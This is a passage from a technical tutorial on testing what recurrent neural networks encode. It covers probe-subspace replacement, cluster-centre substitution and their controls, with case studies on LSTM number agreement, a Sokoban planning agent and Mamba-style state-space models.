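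Training removes such leftovers only if removing them lowers the loss. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested how much irrelevant information sentence encoders keep after learning to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The study built three training sets from MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 such sentence pairs. Each set held one property constant, so that property could not help an encoder choose between the answers. In one set, the main verbs of both sentences were always in the past tense (69,652 pairs). In another, the subjects were always singular (102,452 pairs), and in the third, the direct objects were always singular (43,178 pairs).

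For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples in which the property varied. They then fitted probes with 200 hidden units to predict the property on separate sentences. These are the probe accuracies for an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its hidden states, where chance is 50%:

| Word vectors at the start | Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
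|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| | Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| | Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Random | Tense | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| | Subject number | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| | Object number | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant changed probe accuracy by less than one point. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, but the probes still beat chance without them.

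Training an encoder only on past-tense verbs creates no pressure to discard tense, so the researchers also tested a property that varied at random. An LSTM had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy was lower for LSTMs with fewer hidden units, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep more irrelevant information.

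A network can also give a wrong answer when its hidden state contains the information needed for the right one. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports this for an LSTM trained to restore the suffixes of Basque words. Probes could largely recover the required grammatical information even when the network chose the wrong suffix.

### Replacing only the probe's subspace

A linear probe compares scores, so its answer depends only on the differences between its weight vectors. With K labels, these differences span at most K − 1 dimensions, which form the probe's subspace. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto this subspace. The analyst can then test whether the network uses it:

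1. Fit the probe on one set of strings and compute P.
2. Choose two new strings, w and v, with different labels, and run the network on both to get the hidden states h_w and h_v.
3. Replace the part of h_w that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of h_v:

   h_new = h_w + P(h_v − h_w)

4. Run the network from h_new on several continuations, and check whether it gives the answers that are correct for v.
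5. Repeat this for many pairs of strings, and then with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions.

An example is the language of strings without three consecutive zeros, with w = "1" and v = "100". The network accepts w followed by the empty string, "0" or "00". After the replacement, it should still accept the empty continuation but reject the other two. An edit that broke the network might make it reject everything, which would match two of the three predictions. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, also requires the edit to produce the predicted alternative computation, not just worse performance.

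Replacing a random subspace is a weak control because it barely changes the hidden state. In 100 dimensions, a random three-dimensional subspace contains on average only 3% of the squared length of h_v − h_w. The analyst should therefore also test random changes that are as large as the change made by replacing the identified subspace.

A perfectly accurate probe can still pick out the wrong direction. In the parity network, the score h1 − 10·h2 − 0.5 labels all three hidden states correctly, but the network reads h1 − 2·h2. The table shows what happens to the start state, (0, 0), when the source is the state after "1", (1, 0):

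| Edit to the start state | New state | h1 − 2·h2 | Network continues as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the part along (1, −2) | (0.2, −0.4) | 1 | Odd |
| Replace the part along (1, −10) | (0.01, −0.10) | 0.21 | Even |
| Add the mean Odd state minus the mean Even state | (0, −0.5) | 1 | Odd |

(The means give each distinct hidden state equal weight.)

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen3-8B, a transformer language model that had to track whether a file was locked. Replacing only the part of its activation along the mean difference worked about as well as replacing the whole activation at that position. The direction with the highest decoding accuracy had a recovery score of at most 0.02, and random directions recovered nothing.

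The analyst can also search directly for a subspace in which replacements have the predicted effect, rather than taking the subspace from a probe. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with GRUs and LSTMs that had to output as many response symbols as they had read items. They found a subspace for a single count, which rises while the network reads and falls while it responds. When the search allowed only rotations of the hidden state, small changes to the task could make it fail, so the researchers allowed any invertible linear map in these cases. Because the search optimises the effect of the replacements, the analyst needs to test the subspace on pairs of strings that the search didn't use.

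### Why swapping the whole state proves nothing

In a single-layer recurrent network, the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next symbol. Replacing all of h_w with h_v therefore makes the network continue exactly as it would after v, whatever its weights, even if they are random. For an LSTM, this requires replacing both the hidden and cell vectors.

The swap is still a useful check that the intervention code works, and it is more informative in a network with several recurrent layers, because the layers that are not swapped still carry information about the earlier inputs. Even then, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* notes, replacing a whole vector can transfer several properties at once, so a successful swap does not show which of them mattered.

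### Replacing each state with its cluster's centre

Subspace replacement tests a probe's labels. To test clusters, the analyst can remove all the variation inside them and see whether the network still works:

1. Cluster the hidden states from one set of strings and store the centres.
2. Run the network on new strings. After each symbol, replace the hidden state with the nearest centre before reading the next symbol.
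3. Compare the answers with those of the unmodified network, separately for each string length.

The one-unit network from earlier sections, h_t = 0.4 h_(t−1) + 0.6 x_t, illustrates what a positive result means. Suppose its readout accepts strings that end in 1, with a threshold at 0.5, and the two cluster centres are 0.2 and 0.8. From 0.2, reading a 1 gives 0.68, which is closer to 0.8. From 0.8, reading a 0 gives 0.32, which is closer to 0.2. The other two transitions stay in the same cluster, so the network classifies strings of every length correctly. The original hidden state encodes the whole string, including its parity, but replacing each state with the nearest centre removes everything except the last symbol. The network therefore does not need the rest for this task.

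The test fails when a cluster combines states that the network must distinguish to do the task. The earlier Some-zeros cluster, for example, combines states for strings that end in one zero with states for strings that end in two.

If the hidden state is replaced with a cluster centre at every step, the network can have only as many states as there are centres. It then makes the same transitions as the automaton that Zeng and colleagues extracted by running the network from each centre, so the test measures that automaton's fidelity. Like other extracted automata, the modified network can be more accurate than the original on long strings, because the replacements stop the hidden state from drifting. The analyst should also replace a single state and then let the network run unmodified, to see whether it corrects the difference this introduces.

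The number of centres matters, because if every state has its own centre, replacing states with their centres changes nothing. Two further controls help interpret a failure. The first moves each state the same distance as the replacement did, but in a random direction, to test whether the network is sensitive to any change of that size. The second replaces each state with another real state from its cluster, because the network may never reach the centre. For the same reason, it is unclear why Zeng and colleagues lost accuracy when they rounded a trained network's hidden values. The rounding may have removed variation that mattered, or the rounded values may have been poor substitutes for the real states.

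### How interventions mislead

An edited hidden state may be one that the network never produces. In the parity table above, all three edits make h2 negative, which is impossible for a ReLU unit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is common. If the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can give a point √2·r from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also measures such departures in three widely used intervention methods.

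The departure is harmless if it does not affect later computations, as with any change to the parity network that leaves h1 − 2·h2 the same. It can mislead if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose the parity network had a third unit that stored max(0, −h2) from the previous step and added ten times this value to the readout. This unit would always be 0 in normal operation. After the failed edit along (1, −10), the answers on "nothing", "0" and "00" would be even, odd and even. An analyst who tested only "0" would wrongly conclude that the edit had worked.

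Grant, Han and colleagues reduce how far edited states depart from natural ones by adding a penalty when they learn the subspace. A simpler precaution is to measure the distance from each edited state to the nearest natural state and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring natural states.

Redundant copies cause the opposite error. If a network stores parity in three places and follows the majority, changing one copy has no effect, although the network uses all three. To look for copies, the analyst can remove the first probe's subspace from the data and fit another probe to what remains. The analyst can then edit all the subspaces together.

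An edit can also change properties correlated with the label. For example, strings in the "no final zeros" state usually end in 1, while strings with one or two final zeros always end in 0, so an edit meant to change the number of final zeros might change only the network's record of the last symbol. Choosing pairs of strings that share the last symbol, such as "10" and "100", rules out this explanation. The analyst should also check that the edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

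| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change as predicted on several continuations, and equally large random edits do not have this effect | Later computation responds to this part of the state as it would to the label | The network may normally use other copies as well, or a correlated property |
| Answers change, but not as predicted | The edit disturbed the network | The network may or may not use the label |
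| Answers do not change | The network did not depend on this part alone, at this step, for these answers | It may use another direction, another copy or a nonlinear code |
| Centre replacement preserves the answers | The cluster alone is enough for the tested strings | The network may use the variation on other strings |
| Centre replacement changes the answers | These centres cannot stand in for the states | The variation may matter, or the centres may be unnatural states |

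A failed edit is more informative if the same method has succeeded on a similar network known to use the property. Even then, the failure is evidence only against codes that the method can change. Linear edits, for example, failed on the magnitude codes that Csordás and colleagues found in small GRUs.

### Number agreement in an LSTM

An early intervention on a recurrent language model concerned grammatical number, the singular or plural form that an English verb shares with its subject. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested whether a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one when at least three words separated the subject from the verb. Probes on the second layer's cell vector predicted the verb's number with 91% accuracy in sentences the network got right and 65% in those it got wrong,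 a difference that was already present at the subject.

They therefore paused the network after the subject and shifted the hidden and cell vectors slightly to move the probes' predictions towards the correct grammatical number. The network then processed the rest of the sentence normally.

| Test sentences | Number | Accuracy without the edit | Accuracy with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 78.1% | 85.4% |
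| With random words of the same categories | 369 | 70.7% | 75.6% |

For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network originally preferred "suggest" to "suggests" by 0.06 in log-probability. After the edit, it preferred "suggests" by 0.75. The edit also raised probe accuracy at later words and in the LSTM's gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. This supports their claim that the network carried the edited information forward.

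The evidence is limited. With the edit, the network got about three more of the original sentences right and about 18 more of the others. Because the edit always used the correct answer, the higher accuracy is evidence about how the network works but could not be achieved in practice. Giulianelli and colleagues report no edits in random directions or towards the wrong grammatical number. If the network uses the directions along which it was edited, edits towards the wrong number should lower its accuracy.

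### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent has three LSTM layers, each a grid with 32 cell values per square of the board, and it updates each layer three times per move.

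For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or that the agent never would. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both kinds did much better than probes given only the board. When the agent had to wait for five moves, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra updates, as one would expect if the agent were improving a plan.

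For the intervention, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to start the agent, or the box, on the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used random vectors of similar length as a control.

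| Route changed | Layer | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success rates for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five sets of vectors. The best measure of the probe vectors' effect is therefore the difference between the columns, which ranges from 25 to 77 points. Each rate covers 200 levels, but these are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

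In the researchers' examples, the plan decoded after the edit also followed the long route. Together with the success rates, this is good evidence that the agent uses these directions to choose its route. But because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, the experiment does not show that the agent would keep an edited plan by itself.

### State-space and other modern recurrent models

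Mamba, a recent family of recurrent language models, consists of state-space layers. Each layer updates its state by

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

where x_t represents the current token, and the layer computes A_t and B_t from it. A_t controls how much of the old state remains, and B_t controls how the token enters it.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared small models on associative recall. Each model reads 32 key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, called the query, and must return its value. The researchers replaced the relevant key in the list with another. They then restored the original representation at one token, at the input to the second layer, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. These are the percentages for the widest models:

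| Model | Original | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The transformer and Based, a hybrid model, first store the key at the position of its value, then look it up in the second layer. Mamba and DeltaNet finish the lookup at the query before the second layer begins. Restoring the query therefore shows when these models retrieve the answer, but not how. Further edits inside Mamba traced the link between key and value to a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. The recurrent state then handles retrieval, so examining that state alone would miss the first step.

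These models can also carry information forward in several stores. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) edits the recurrent matrices of Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and RWKV-7 but leaves their other stores unchanged. Mamba-2 and Falcon-H1 keep recent inputs for their convolutions, RWKV-7 keeps the previous token's representation, and Falcon-H1 also has an attention cache. If an edit to the matrices has no effect, the model may be using information from one of these other stores.

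In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5 and reported an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba model, they selected 668 of the 768 activation subspaces. The gain shows that the strength of these activations matters, but an edit this broad cannot show what any particular direction stores.

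In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) combined probes with much narrower edits in two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were given a name and then a phonebook, and had to recall that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, even though the name given at the start identified which entry to keep. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

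In each layer, a gate controls how strongly a token changes the recurrent state. The researchers copied the gate values for the roughly ten tokens of the right number from a run with the marker to a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level with the marker, and copying the values the other way lowered it to the level without the marker. Increasing the original gate values made accuracy nearly perfect, and decreasing them reduced it sharply.

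Probes then showed why the unmarked entry was a problem. Without the marker, the token representations took nearly ten layers to show clearly which entry was relevant, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. Copying the gates improved performance most in the early and middle layers, including some where a probe could already identify the right entry but the gates did not yet respond to it. In those layers, copying made the gates act on information that was already present.
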